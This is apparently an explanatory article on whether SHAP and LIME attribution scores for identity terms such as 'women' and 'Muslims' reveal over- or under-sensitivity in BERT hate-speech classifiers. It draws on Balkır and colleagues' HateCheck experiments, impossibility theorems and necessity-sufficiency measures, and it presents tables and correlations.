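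Averaging the two effects loses the difference between them, which game theorists call the interaction of the two words. *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (2019) explains that one established rule defines it as a word's Shapley value when the other word is always present, minus its value when the other word is always absent. For "hate" and "women", that is 1 − 0 = +1 under A, 0 − 1 = −1 under D, and zero under B and C. The SHAP score alone doesn't determine both effects, but it does when combined with the interaction. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) makes the general point that Shapley values for single features can't show whether features reinforce or duplicate each other.

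*Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (Watson, Gultchin and colleagues, 2021) describes Shapley values as measures of sufficiency alone. A feature's Shapley value is the average amount by which it makes a random set of other features more sufficient for the outcome. This is compatible with the formula above. Adding "women" to "hate" makes the set of words more sufficient for the hateful label, and the size of that increase is also how much the text's label depends on "women". The description is correct, but it could lead someone to mistake a SHAP score of 0.5 for evidence that the word is sufficient.

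### What changes in longer texts

In a text of n words, the Shapley value gives a weight of 1/n each to the effect of a word on its own and the effect of removing it from the full text. In a 20-word post, these two effects together get a tenth of the weight. The rest goes to the word's effect in fragments that contain some but not all of the other words, so the SHAP score is no longer the mean of necessity and sufficiency unless only two of the words matter.

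The text "I hate disgusting women" has two hostile words. If A is extended to flag any text with "women" and at least one hostile word, "women" adds 1 to the output unless SHAP adds it before both hostile words, so its score is 2/3. If D is extended to flag any text with at least one of the three words, "women" adds 1 only when SHAP adds it first, so its score is 1/3. The scores are no longer tied, but "women" again scores higher in A, the sound classifier.

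The SHAP score of "women" in the sound classifier also rises as the text gets more abusive. With m hostile words, the score is m / (m + 1), which is 0.8 for four hostile words, while in B it is still 1. The more hostile words a post contains, the harder it is to tell sound use of an identity term from over-sensitivity by its SHAP score. Yet the sound classifier uses "women" the same way however many hostile words there are, since the word is still necessary for the hateful label and insufficient on its own.

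*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) objects to this splitting with an example that has the same structure. A beetle grows long wings if it lives at a certain temperature and has either of two mutations. If it has both mutations, the temperature is necessary but neither mutation is. People asked to explain the long wings prefer to name the temperature. The paper argues that dividing the outcome among all three causes doesn't match what people want from an explanation. Shapley values would give the temperature 2/3 and each mutation 1/6, just as the sound classifier gives "women" 2/3 and each hostile word 1/6.

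Necessity and sufficiency can also miss a word's role in longer texts. Suppose a classifier flags a text if at least two of "hate", "disgusting" and "women" occur. Removing "women" from "I hate disgusting women" doesn't change the decision, and the classifier doesn't flag "women" alone. Both values are therefore zero under the simplest choice of variants, although the word can affect the classifier's decision. Its SHAP score is 1/3, the same as under the extended D. More varied replacements would reveal the word's role.

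If a classifier's outputs lie between 0 and 1, a SHAP score of exactly 1 means that it flags the word on its own, however long the text is. No word can ever add more than 1, so a word with that score must add 1 in every context, including alone. A score slightly below 1 guarantees much less in a long text. If "women" scores 0.95 in a two-word text, it must add at least 0.90 on its own, but in a ten-word text it need only add 0.50.

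### Explaining a harmless sentence instead

The tie between A and D also disappears if we explain a different sentence. In "I love women", A outputs 0 whichever words we remove, so every word scores 0. D outputs 1 whenever "women" is present, so "women" gets the whole score of 1. LIME gives the same results. "Women" scores 1 for B and 0 for C, so its attribution separates the two over-sensitive classifiers, B and D, from A and C.

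This is because "I love women" contains nothing else that could trigger a flag, so the effect of "women" on its own is the same as the effect of removing it, and averaging the two loses nothing. The sentence can't reveal under-sensitivity, though. For that we would need a sentence like "I hate pizza", where "hate" scores 1 under C and D and 0 under A and B. "Women" doesn't occur in that sentence, so it gets no score.

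Anyone who averages scores over a collection of posts should therefore know what share of them is hateful. If half the sentences are like "I hate women" and half like "I love women", the average SHAP score of "women" is 0.25 for A, 1 for B, 0 for C and 0.75 for D, which distinguishes all four classifiers. If all the sentences are hateful, A and D tie again at 0.5.

But someone who already has harmless sentences about women can run the classifier on them. The verdict on "I love women" is enough to show that B and D are over-sensitive. Attributions can still help when the classifier flags a long harmless post, by suggesting which word caused the flag. They can also show an effect too small to change the verdict, as when "women" raises the output from 0.05 to 0.35 but leaves it below the threshold. The user could also find that effect by comparing the raw output with that for a sentence about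 another group.

### A theorem about attribution methods

The tie between A and D is an invented case, but *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that such cases exist for a wide range of questions about a model. Suppose, for example, that a user sees only the attributions for one example and wants to tell whether the output stays the same or rises when one feature changes a little. If the method is complete and linear, and the models under consideration are varied enough, no rule for reading the attributions is guaranteed to do better than random guessing.

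A method is complete if its scores sum to the output minus the baseline (local accuracy, in SHAP's terminology). Linearity, in this paper's sense, concerns models whose output is a sum of separate functions, one per feature. A method is linear if it gives each feature in such a model the score that feature would get if its function were the whole model. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. Integrated Gradients adds up how strongly the output responds to each feature on the way from a baseline input to the actual one. LIME isn't covered, because it isn't complete.

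The proof uses the fact that for any score and any behavior near the example, there is a model that has both. Two models can therefore behave in opposite ways near the example and still have the same score. The models in the proof consist of a few straight-line pieces, and ordinary neural networks can reproduce them exactly.

The theorem has conditions that matter for text:

- Features must vary continuously, like income or the brightness of a pixel. The paper notes that the proof would also work for features with more than a few separate values, but a word that is either present or absent has only two.
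- The set of possible models must be rich. If the user knows that the model is linear, attributions do reveal how it behaves.
- "No better than a coin toss" refers to the worst case. A rule for reading the scores must work for every model in the set, including models that no training procedure would produce.

The theorem concerns conclusions drawn from the attributions for a single example, so it doesn't rule out learning something from scores on many texts. Nor does it imply that SHAP scores are random or that they fail on most trained classifiers. The logic of the proof also applies to "I hate women". A and D have identical SHAP scores but respond differently when we remove "women", so no rule based on those scores can tell them apart.

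Bilodeau and colleagues also tested whether the problem occurs in trained networks. They trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets, then used attributions to predict whether the output would rise with a feature and whether it was sensitive to that feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every test. LIME and simpler gradient methods did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but not on images. None of the datasets contained text, and the tests used small changes to numerical features, which have no close equivalent for words.

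They advise defining the question precisely and then querying the model directly. For continuous features, this can take many runs. In one of their examples, with ten features and a model whose output can't change too abruptly, it takes about 20,000 runs to detect at least 90% of the cases where a small change in the features matters, without false alarms. Identity terms require far fewer runs because there are few alternatives to try. Two runs, on "I love women" and "I hate pizza", are enough to tell all four invented classifiers apart. A real classifier has to be tested on more sentences, since it may respond differently to one friendly sentence than to another.

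Attributions can also change when a model is retrained. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful to each model, complete, and stable across equally good models. In one of its examples, SHAP can rank a borrower's income first in about half of 20 retrained models and another, correlated feature first in the rest. The scores are correct for each model. But if hostile words and an identity term usually occur together in the training data, one classifier's attributions may not apply to its retrained successor.

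### Are top-ranked features necessary or sufficient?

In *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations*, Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues (2020) measured how often features with high LIME or SHAP scores were necessary or sufficient for a trained model's prediction. They used three datasets on income and credit, with 8 to 20 features such as education and loan grade. For each of 200 test cases per dataset, they ranked the features by score.

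They then used two programs that search for changes to a case that would reverse the model's decision. To test necessity, they let the programs change only one of the three top-ranked features. To test sufficiency, they held that feature fixed and let the programs change everything else. If the programs could still reverse the decision, the feature wasn't sufficient for it.

Top-ranked features often failed both tests. On the German credit data, which has 20 features, changing a single top-ranked feature produced the requested reversals less than half the time, and often less than 30% of the time. Changing the features outside the top three almost always succeeded. Sufficiency was near zero on two of the datasets. On the third, the lender's own loan grade dominated the model, but its sufficiency was still below 20% with the program that looks for varied solutions.

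However, these tests are hard to pass. Changing 17 features together naturally reverses more decisions than changing one. The search programs also look for combinations that reverse the decision, whereas Balkır and colleagues measure sufficiency with replacements that a language model proposes. A feature could bring about the decision in nearly every ordinary case and still fail if the program finds one unusual exception. The rankings were still somewhat informative, since features with higher LIME and SHAP scores generally had higher necessity. The main exception was the feature that LIME ranked second on the income data, usually a person's education.

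An example from the conference poster by Mothilal and colleagues shows that two features can get different scores even when both are necessary for a decision. A model outputs yes if 0.45 × x₁ + 0.1 × x₂ is at least 0.5, where both features range from 0 to 1. If both are 1, the total is 0.55, and reducing either one far enough changes the output to no. Both features are therefore necessary, and neither is sufficient. LIME nevertheless gives x₁ a score of 0.34 and x₂ a score of 0.07, while SHAP gives them 0.69 and 0.28. The scores reflect how much each feature can change the total, but the decision depends on whether the total reaches 0.5.

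Later work found similar mismatches in other kinds of data. *A unified framework for evaluating the robustness of machine-learning interpretability* (2026) reports cases in oil and gas exploration data where ranking features by LIME or SHAP score gave a different order than ranking them by necessity or sufficiency. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) tested several attribution methods, including a version of SHAP, on 20 brain scans that a classifier had labeled as showing a hemorrhage. Many of the methods identified regions sufficient for the label, but none identified the necessary regions.

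The scans resemble classifier D. When a scan shows several hemorrhages, one or two can be enough for the label, so removing one may not change it. In the scans the paper shows, the smallest sufficient region never covered all the hemorrhages, while the necessary region included at least part of each one. A hateful post with several hostile words and an identity term can have the same kind of redundancy, but none of these studies tested text. Finding out how often this redundancy misleads people who use SHAP or LIME on hate-speech classifiers would require measuring it on a real one.

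## What happened when the scores were checked against HateCheck error rates?

In a paper published in July 2022, Balkır and colleagues compared SHAP and LIME scores with HateCheck error rates for six classifiers. SHAP scores tended to be higher where a classifier flagged more harmless sentences about a group. But two classifiers had almost the same SHAP score for "Muslims", even though one flagged three and a half times as many harmless sentences about Muslims as the other. LIME scores were less consistent with the error rates.

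Few people had checked attributions this way. For a review published the month before, *Challenges in Applying Explainability Methods to Improve the Fairness of NLP Models*, Balkır, Kiritchenko and colleagues (2022) searched a large archive of language-processing papers for studies that used explanation methods to investigate social bias. They found only a handful, and all but one used attributions to illustrate a bias on a few examples. One of these ran SHAP on just two texts to show that a hate-speech classifier was politically biased.

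### Six classifiers from three datasets

The team trained BERT classifiers on three datasets named after their first authors: Davidson (24,783 tweets), Founta (78,057 tweets) and Vidgen (23,420 Reddit posts). All three label hate speech separately from other abuse, so the team could train two classifiers on each, a "hate" version trained to flag only hate speech and an "abuse" version trained to flag abuse of any kind.

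Röttger and colleagues count 1,430 hateful tweets and another 19,190 offensive ones in the Davidson data. Davidson-hate was trained to flag only the hateful tweets, which made up 6% of its training data, while Davidson-abuse was trained to flag both kinds, which made up 83%.

The team trained each classifier once, using the same settings Röttger and colleagues had used for HateCheck. On held-out posts, the three hate versions had macro F1 scores of 0.67 to 0.71, Vidgen-abuse scored 0.72, and Founta-abuse and Davidson-abuse both scored 0.93. Macro F1 combines missed posts and false alarms, averaged over the two labels, and a perfect score is 1.

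The team computed the attributions on explicitly hateful HateCheck sentences (F1 to F3), 60 about women and 60 about Muslims. They averaged each score for the identity term over the sentences that the classifier correctly flagged. They left out harmless sentences because they consider it unnatural to ask why an ordinary remark like "I would like some coffee" is not hate speech. They ran SHAP and LIME with the default settings for text.

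Because each average includes only the sentences a classifier flagged, two classifiers' averages may cover different sentences. The paper doesn't report how many, but the number could be small for Davidson-hate on "women". Röttger and colleagues' BERT classifier, trained on the same tweets and labels, classified only 147 of the 421 template sentences about women correctly. Wang and Song count 325 hateful sentences among those 421, so that classifier caught at most about 45% of the hateful ones.

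The error rates come from other HateCheck sentences. For over-sensitivity, the team used the 45 neutral and positive sentences about each group (F18 and F19). For under-sensitivity, they used 192 sentences that abuse objects, individuals or non-protected groups (F22 to F24). They made three predictions:

- Identity terms should be less necessary for classifiers trained on abuse labels, since abuse doesn't need a protected target.
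- High sufficiency on the hateful sentences should go with many false positives on F18 and F19.
- Low necessity on the hateful sentences should go with many false positives on F22 to F24.

### How the team estimated necessity and sufficiency

To estimate how necessary and how sufficient each word is for the flag, the team made many variants of each sentence:

1. Pick some of the words at random and blank them out. Neighboring blanks merge into one gap.
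2. Let a language model write something into each gap.
3. Run the classifier on the result.
4. For the necessity of "women", take the variants that replaced "women" and calculate how often the flag disappeared. A variant with k replaced words gets a weight proportional to 1/k.
5. For its sufficiency, take the variants that kept "women" and calculate how often the flag remained, minus a baseline. If the sentence has n words, a variant with k replaced words gets a weight of 1/(n − k).

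Both weights divide the credit equally among the words involved. If changing three words removes a flag, each gets a third of the credit. If a flag remains when only two of the original words are left, each of those two gets half.

The gap-filling model comes from *Enabling Language Models to Fill in the Blanks* (Donahue, Lee and Liang, 2020). An ordinary language model continues a text from left to right, so it can't use what comes after a gap. BERT uses the text on both sides, but it must be given the number of missing tokens. Donahue and colleagues solved both problems by rearranging the training text. They turned "She ate leftover pasta for lunch" into "She ate ___ for ___", followed by the answers "leftover pasta" and "lunch". A left-to-right model such as GPT-2 then processes the whole sentence before generating the answers, which can be as long as needed.

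In a test with five-sentence stories, people tried to find the machine-written sentence that had replaced one of the originals. They failed 45% of the time when the new model had written the sentence and 20% of the time when BERT had. Balkır and colleagues needed only words and short phrases, so they trained GPT-2 to fill gaps of that size. They trained it on 130,430 harmless texts from Twitter, Reddit, Wikipedia discussions and news comments.

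The 120 hateful sentences gave 66,120 variants. For each word, about 100 variants replaced it and another 100 kept it. All six classifiers scored the same variants, so differences between the classifiers can't come from lucky or unlucky replacements. Most replacements were inoffensive, but variants with more gaps were less fluent. Some variants went beyond what HateCheck tests. For "I hate [IDENTITY]", the model produced "I hate surprises" and "I hate crying", which aren't hostile to an object or a person.

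Because the credit is shared, a sufficiency of 0.25 doesn't necessarily indicate over-sensitivity. An invented classifier that flags only texts with both "hate" and "women" would flag "I hate women". Variants of that sentence that keep "women" can replace "I" (weight 1/2), "hate" (weight 1/2) or both (weight 1). Only the first kind still gets flagged. If all three kinds are equally common, the estimated sufficiency of "women" is the flagged weight divided by the total weight, or 0.5 / 2 = 0.25, although the word alone never triggers a flag. In a five-word sentence with one hostile word, the same calculation gives 0.38. A sound classifier would therefore get estimates in this range.

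### Masking instead of rewriting

The team repeated the estimates, filling the same gaps with BERT's mask placeholder instead of generated text. This is faster and closer to what SHAP does by default with a BERT classifier, but it works only for classifiers that have such a placeholder.

With masking, necessity fell in all twelve combinations of classifier and group, by 0.20 on average and by up to 0.35. The order of the classifiers changed little, and Balkır and colleagues conclude that the masking results support the same hypotheses. But the sufficiency values changed by no more than 0.01 in any combination, which is surprisingly little given how much the two sets of texts differ, and Balkır and colleagues don't comment on it. Until someone reruns the masking variant, it would be safer to count it as a second measurement of necessity only.

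### The scores and the error rates

The table shows the share of harmless F18 and F19 sentences that each classifier flagged, along with the average scores of the identity term in the hateful sentences.

| Classifier | Group | False-positive rate | SHAP | LIME | Necessity | Necessity (masked) | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founta-hate | women | 0.02 | 0.36 | 0.018 | 0.82 | 0.53 | 0.29 |
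| Founta-abuse | women | 0.02 | −0.07 | 0.011 | 0.54 | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Davidson-hate | women | 0.02 | 0.01 | −0.021 | 0.58 | 0.44 | 0.21 |
| Davidson-abuse | women | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.001 | 0.82 | 0.55 | 0.43 |
| Vidgen-hate | women | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.012 | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| Vidgen-abuse | women | 0.42 | 0.66 | 0.045 | 0.82 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| Founta-hate | Muslims | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.013 | 0.89 | 0.72 | 0.81 |
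| Founta-abuse | Muslims | 0.78 | 0.39 | 0.042 | 0.65 | 0.36 | 0.82 |
| Davidson-hate | Muslims | 0.78 | 0.89 | −0.002 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.74 |
| Davidson-abuse | Muslims | 0.22 | 0.37 | −0.032 | 0.83 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Vidgen-hate | Muslims | 0.82 | 0.95 | 0.042 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| Vidgen-abuse | Muslims | 0.96 | 0.75 | 0.087 | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.88 |

Sufficiency matched the team's prediction. It was at least 0.74 in all five cases with a false-positive rate of 0.78 or more. In the three cases where the classifier flagged only one harmless sentence in 45, sufficiency was between 0.21 and 0.34, close to the value calculated for a sound classifier on "I hate women".

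Five of the six classifiers flagged many more harmless sentences about Muslims than about women. In *Disentangling Hate Across Target Identities*, Jin, Wanner and Koya (2024) found the same split in five other classifiers. They filled each of 333 HateCheck templates with all seven groups, and every classifier gave higher average hate scores to sentences about Muslims, gay people and Black people than to the same sentences about women and disabled people. The largest difference from a template's typical score was 34 percentage points, for Black people, in a classifier whose makers had tried to remove such biases. So the gap between "women" and "Muslims" isn't unique to Balkır and colleagues' training runs, though one classifier, Davidson-abuse, lacks it.

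The experiment would be hard to repeat on the newest systems. The four language models that Wang and Song tested in September 2026 rarely flag harmless mentions of a group, so there are few false positives for attribution scores to predict. The models' remaining bias is mostly in which hateful sentences they miss. One missed hateful sentences about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same sentences about other groups, and another missed them 4.4 points more often. Balkır and colleagues' results therefore apply mainly to smaller classifiers trained on labeled posts.

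The prediction about labels mostly held too. The identity term was less necessary in the abuse version than in the hate version for both groups in the Founta and Vidgen data, and for Muslims in the Davidson data. The exception was "women" in the Davidson data (0.58 with hate labels, 0.82 with abuse labels). SHAP scores followed the same pattern, including the exception. LIME scores were lower for the abuse version in only two of the six comparisons.

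The remaining prediction concerns abuse without a protected target. The next table shows how often each classifier flagged it:

| Classifier | Non-protected groups (F24) | Individuals (F23) | Objects (F22) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founta-hate | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Founta-abuse | 0.45 | 0.72 | 0.37 |
| Davidson-hate | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| Davidson-abuse | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.14 |
| Vidgen-hate | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
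| Vidgen-abuse | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.00 |

Founta-abuse has the lowest necessity for both identity terms and the highest rate in every column. Vidgen-hate has the highest necessity and flagged one of the 192 sentences. An abuse classifier is supposed to flag insults to individuals, so the column for objects is the fairest test of the abuse versions. Founta-abuse flagged more than a third of the hostile remarks about objects such as cauliflower, and Vidgen-abuse flagged none.

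The evidence on necessity is more limited than the evidence on sufficiency. HateCheck tests F22 to F24 mention no protected group, so each of the six classifiers has only one set of error rates to compare with its necessity scores. Under Davidson-hate, for example, necessity is 0.58 for "women" and 0.91 for "Muslims", but both scores have to be compared with the same error rates.

### Where the scores missed a difference

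Balkır and colleagues point out three comparisons that SHAP or LIME got wrong.

The Founta-abuse and Davidson-abuse classifiers have SHAP scores of 0.39 and 0.37 for "Muslims". The standard deviations across sentences are 0.25 and 0.20, so the difference of 0.02 is too small to be meaningful. Yet Founta-abuse flagged 35 of the 45 harmless sentences about Muslims, while Davidson-abuse flagged 10. The SHAP scores gave no reason to prefer Davidson-abuse. The classifiers' sufficiency scores differ clearly, at 0.82 and 0.41. Their necessity scores differ in the opposite direction, at 0.65 and 0.83, so a score that blends sufficiency and necessity hides much of the difference between the classifiers.

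Davidson-hate also flagged 35 of the 45 harmless sentences about Muslims, but its average LIME score for "Muslims" is −0.002, which, taken at face value, means the word made no difference to the classifier. SHAP gives the same word 0.89. The two methods therefore lead to opposite conclusions about this classifier, and only SHAP's fits the error rate.

The third comparison is between Founta-abuse and Vidgen-hate on the word "women". Their LIME scores are nearly identical, at 0.011 and 0.012, but they make opposite mistakes. Founta-abuse flagged one of the 45 harmless sentences about women and roughly half of the abuse aimed at unprotected targets. Vidgen-hate flagged 16 of the harmless sentences and almost none of the abuse aimed at unprotected targets. Their SHAP scores differ widely, at −0.07 and 0.89.

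The table contains other mismatches between attribution scores and error counts that the paper doesn't discuss. Founta-hate has a slightly higher LIME score for "women" than for "Muslims", although it flagged 1 harmless sentence about women and 35 about Muslims. Vidgen-hate on "women" and Davidson-hate on "Muslims" have the same SHAP score, 0.89, but they flagged 16 and 35 harmless sentences respectively. Their sufficiency values, 0.71 and 0.74, don't distinguish them much either.

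All the LIME averages are close to zero, the largest being 0.087. In nine of the twelve cases, the standard deviation across sentences is larger than the average. The invented over-sensitive classifiers had LIME scores of 0.41 and 1 for "women" in "I hate women", so the real scores are far smaller than one would expect from classifiers that flag most harmless mentions of Muslims.

### Correlations across all twelve cases

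Three chosen comparisons can show that a score sometimes fails but not how often. Balkır and colleagues didn't calculate a correlation between scores and error rates, so the following figures are a new calculation from their published averages. Each figure is the correlation between a score on the hateful sentences and the false-positive rate on F18 and F19. The 95% intervals come from the standard Fisher method, which treats the twelve cases as independent.

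| Score | All twelve cases | 95% interval | Women only | Muslims only | Leaving out one dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | 0.95 | 0.83 to 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.92 to 0.98 |
| SHAP | 0.76 | 0.33 to 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.62 | 0.65 to 0.82 |
| LIME | 0.62 | 0.07 to 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.83 | 0.41 to 0.75 |
| Necessity | 0.49 | −0.12 to 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.06 | 0.36 to 0.59 |

Sufficiency has the highest correlation in every column, which fits its definition as the score for over-sensitivity. SHAP ranks second overall and LIME third, but LIME's rank is uncertain because it does better than SHAP on "Muslims" and worse on "women".

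These numbers are weak evidence on their own. The twelve cases are not independent, because each classifier appears twice, each dataset produced two classifiers, all six classifiers started from the same BERT model, and both groups appear in the same sentence templates. The intervals therefore probably understate the true uncertainty. Part of each overall correlation also arises because most of the classifiers treat "Muslims" worse than "women".

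The correlations within one group avoid that problem, but each is based on six data points. For "Muslims", five of the six false-positive rates lie between 0.78 and 0.96, and the sixth, from Davidson-abuse, falls outside that range. Without that classifier, SHAP's correlation drops from 0.62 to 0.07 and sufficiency's from 0.97 to 0.66.

Balkir, Nejadgholi and colleagues trained each classifier in *necessity-sufficiency* only once, so nobody knows how much the figures would change with another run on the same data. Others could find out, because the team published the code for training the models and reproducing the results, along with all the classifiers' training data except the Founta tweets.

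A simpler test is whether the more biased of two classifiers gets the higher score. For the same group, 14 pairs of classifiers have false-positive rates that differ by more than 0.2. SHAP and sufficiency both give the more biased classifier the higher score in all 14 pairs, and LIME does in 11. SHAP's 14 successes include Founta-abuse and Davidson-abuse, but their scores, 0.39 and 0.37, are too close to act on. SHAP's weakness in these data is that the size of a difference in scores is a poor guide to the size of the difference in errors.

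Within each of the six classifiers, the group with more false positives has the higher SHAP score, but the size of the SHAP gap doesn't reliably show how far apart the false-positive rates are. Vidgen-hate's SHAP scores for the two groups are close (0.89 and 0.95), while its false-positive rates are 0.36 and 0.82. Davidson-abuse has a similar SHAP gap (0.42 and 0.37), but its false-positive rates are 0.31 and 0.22.

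Under-sensitivity can be checked by comparing a classifier's average score over the two groups with the share of the 192 F22 to F24 sentences that it flagged. The correlation is −0.89 for necessity, −0.76 for SHAP and 0.28 for LIME. Classifiers with low necessity or SHAP scores therefore tend to flag more abuse regardless of its target. With only six classifiers, though, the interval for SHAP runs from −0.97 to 0.14, which includes zero correlation.

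### SHAP as a blend of necessity and sufficiency

When only two words in a text matter, a word's SHAP score is exactly the mean of its necessity and its sufficiency. HateCheck sentences average about nine words, and BERT can respond to all of them, but the published averages still fit the formula well. Across the twelve cases, SHAP scores have a correlation of 0.97 with the mean of masked necessity and sufficiency (95% interval 0.91 to 0.99, with the same caveats as before). The correlation is 0.92 with masked necessity alone and 0.83 with sufficiency alone. With necessity values from generated text instead of masked text, the correlation with the mean is 0.96, so the result doesn't depend on the choice of replacement.

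The mean of necessity and sufficiency is not on the same scale as SHAP: it ranges from 0.27 to 0.91, while SHAP ranges from −0.07 to 0.95. This is roughly as expected if the shared credit lifts low values of necessity and sufficiency above zero. LIME doesn't fit the pattern, and its correlation with SHAP is only 0.40.

If SHAP is close to a blend of the two, an extreme score should be easier to interpret than one in the middle, and the results in the table are consistent with this. In the two cases with SHAP scores near zero, the classifier flagged only one of 45 harmless sentences. In the six cases with scores of 0.66 or higher, it flagged at least 16. The other four scores, between 0.36 and 0.42, are almost indistinguishable given how much scores vary between sentences, yet the classifiers flagged 1, 10, 14 and 35 harmless sentences. SHAP scores contain much of the information about over-sensitivity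 in these classifiers, but a middling score can occur with almost no over-sensitivity or a great deal.

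## Why might the scores have missed these differences?

The SHAP miss and the LIME misses probably have different causes. SHAP gave Founta-abuse and Davidson-abuse nearly the same score for "Muslims" largely because it averages two effects that differed in opposite directions between the two classifiers. Better estimation wouldn't change that. LIME's scores were so close to zero that the most likely reason is a fault in the experiment's set-up, although there is no direct evidence of one. Other practical problems affect both methods, but most are too small on short test sentences to explain the misses.

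### LIME's tiny scores

Founta-hate flagged 35 of the 45 harmless sentences about Muslims, yet its average LIME score for "Muslims" was 0.013. Mardaoui and Garreau proved that LIME gives a word a score of 1 if the classifier reacts to that word alone. Founta-hate doesn't react to "Muslims" alone, but other measurements by Balkır and colleagues show that it depended heavily on the word. By their weighted count, the flag disappeared in 89% of the variants that replaced "Muslims" and remained in at least 81% of those that kept it. A linear model fitted to outputs like these should give "Muslims" a coefficient of several tenths. Balkır and colleagues don't comment on the size of the LIME scores.

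Several ordinary explanations don't account for the missed differences. With LIME's default of 5,000 altered texts, random sampling adds an error of roughly 0.02 to a single score on a short sentence, and averaging over dozens of sentences reduces it further. The ridge penalty has a negligible effect with that many texts. The published standard deviations are also too small for positive and negative scores to have cancelled out much in the averages. They imply that the average absolute score was at most about 0.11 in each of the twelve cases.

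LIME also works reasonably well on similar classifiers. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) tested it on BERT classifiers for six tasks, using a version that makes BERT ignore words instead of deleting them. On one task, removing the words LIME ranked highest lowered the classifier's confidence by an average of 82 percentage points. *Exploring the Plausibility of Hate and Counter Speech Detectors with Explainable AI* (2024) compared LIME with two other attribution methods on BERT-like classifiers, and removing the words LIME ranked highest changed the outputs most.

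LIME scores for hate speech are usually larger than this. *Unsupervised Evaluation of Explanations for Hate Speech Classification in Portuguese* (Carvalho, Gonçalo Oliveira and Silva, 2026) applied LIME to two classifiers of Instagram comments, and the ten highest-scoring words had mean scores of 0.24 to 0.43. The comparison with BERT is loose, because those words were the top ten from a whole vocabulary and the classifiers were built from decision trees. But "Muslims" should be among the top words for a classifier that flags most harmless mentions of Muslims.

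This leaves a fault in the set-up, but we can't tell from the scores which one. If the code had matched the outputs to the wrong altered texts, the scores would be pure noise, but Vidgen-abuse's average of 0.087 for "Muslims" is too large for chance, given a standard deviation of 0.062 over what should be dozens of sentences. If the scores were just in a different unit, they would all be too small but would keep their signs. Yet Davidson-abuse's average for "Muslims" is negative (−0.032), although replacing the word usually removed the flag.

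It's also possible that nothing went wrong, and that the classifiers reacted very differently to deleted words than to masked or replaced ones. Someone could check by rerunning the team's published notebooks and printing LIME's score for every word of a few sentences. Until then, the two LIME misses (Davidson-hate on "Muslims", and Founta-abuse compared with Vidgen-hate on "women") are weak evidence against LIME itself, and even weaker evidence about SHAP.

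### LIME's bandwidth

The bandwidth controls how much weight LIME gives to texts with many deleted words. In one experiment by Mardaoui and Garreau, the word "came" had a negative score at a bandwidth of about 10 (in the software's units) and a positive one above 20. They know of no principled way to choose the bandwidth and consider the default of 25 unsatisfactory in many respects.

The choice can even reverse a comparison between a sound classifier and a biased one. Take a five-word sentence that contains "hate" and "women", a sound classifier that needs both words to flag a text, and a biased one that needs only one of them. Mardaoui and Garreau's formula gives these scores for "women":

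| Bandwidth | Sound classifier | Biased classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.86 | 0.14 |
| 25 (default) | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| 50 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| 100 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Very large | 0.45 | 0.55 |

With a narrow bandwidth, LIME mostly measures what happens when a single word is removed. A wider bandwidth gives more weight to short fragments, including those that contain "women" but not "hate", which only the biased classifier flags. The biased classifier gets the higher score only at bandwidths well above the default.

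Bandwidth could therefore contribute to LIME's misses, but it can't explain scores near zero. If a classifier flags every text with "women", LIME gives the word a score of 1 at any bandwidth, and Founta-hate behaved similarly with "Muslims".

In the text version of LIME, a bandwidth far smaller than the default would make all the weights so small that the ridge penalty would push every score toward zero. *Explaining the Explainer* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) showed a similar problem for numerical data, where a poor choice of parameters can remove important features from LIME's explanation. But Balkır and colleagues report using the default settings.

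### Unnatural text

SHAP and LIME both give the classifier texts unlike any in its training data, such as "I with Muslims" or a sentence full of mask placeholders. Its output may change because the text is strange rather than because a particular word is missing.

Hase and colleagues illustrate the problem with an extreme case in which someone trains BERT to classify the sentiment of single words, then explains its outputs by masking. Each explanation compares the classifier's output on a word with its output on a placeholder alone. The placeholder never appeared in the training examples, so the output on it depends on BERT's pretraining and the random initialization for fine-tuning. The resulting score partly reflects these two factors, although people expect it to reflect what the classifier learned about the word.

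Balkır and colleagues argue that a masked sentence is unfamiliar to the finished classifier because the later training on labeled posts contains no placeholders, even though BERT's initial training to predict hidden words did include them.

To compare ways of removing words, Hase and colleagues trained BERT and the closely related RoBERTa on two datasets, with ten random starts each. They removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random and recorded how far accuracy fell. Accuracy fell least when they replaced the tokens with mask placeholders or had the model ignore them. For RoBERTa on a dataset of movie reviews, deleting tokens lowered accuracy by up to 4.7 points more than the best method did. Replacing tokens with likely alternatives from a language model often gave accuracy more than 10 points below that of the best method. This result is hard to interpret because a fluent replacement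 can change a sentence's meaning so that the original label no longer applies.

Kim and colleagues, and separately Harbecke and Alt, proposed such replacements in 2020 to keep the altered text natural. Their method replaces one word at a time with BERT's suggestions and averages the classifier's outputs, weighted by the probability BERT assigns to each suggestion. In *Double Trouble*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021) found no evidence that this works better than deleting the word. Deleting one word lowered accuracy by only 1 to 5 points on their three datasets, so the replacements had little unnaturalness to correct.

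The replacement method is also flawed because it gives near-zero scores to words that BERT can predict from their neighbors. BERT mostly puts the same word back, so the output hardly changes. In "hot air balloons", all three words scored near zero both before and after Pham and colleagues replaced part of the classifier's weights with random numbers. BERT predicted the missing word correctly about 49% to 65% of the time, so this affects many words.

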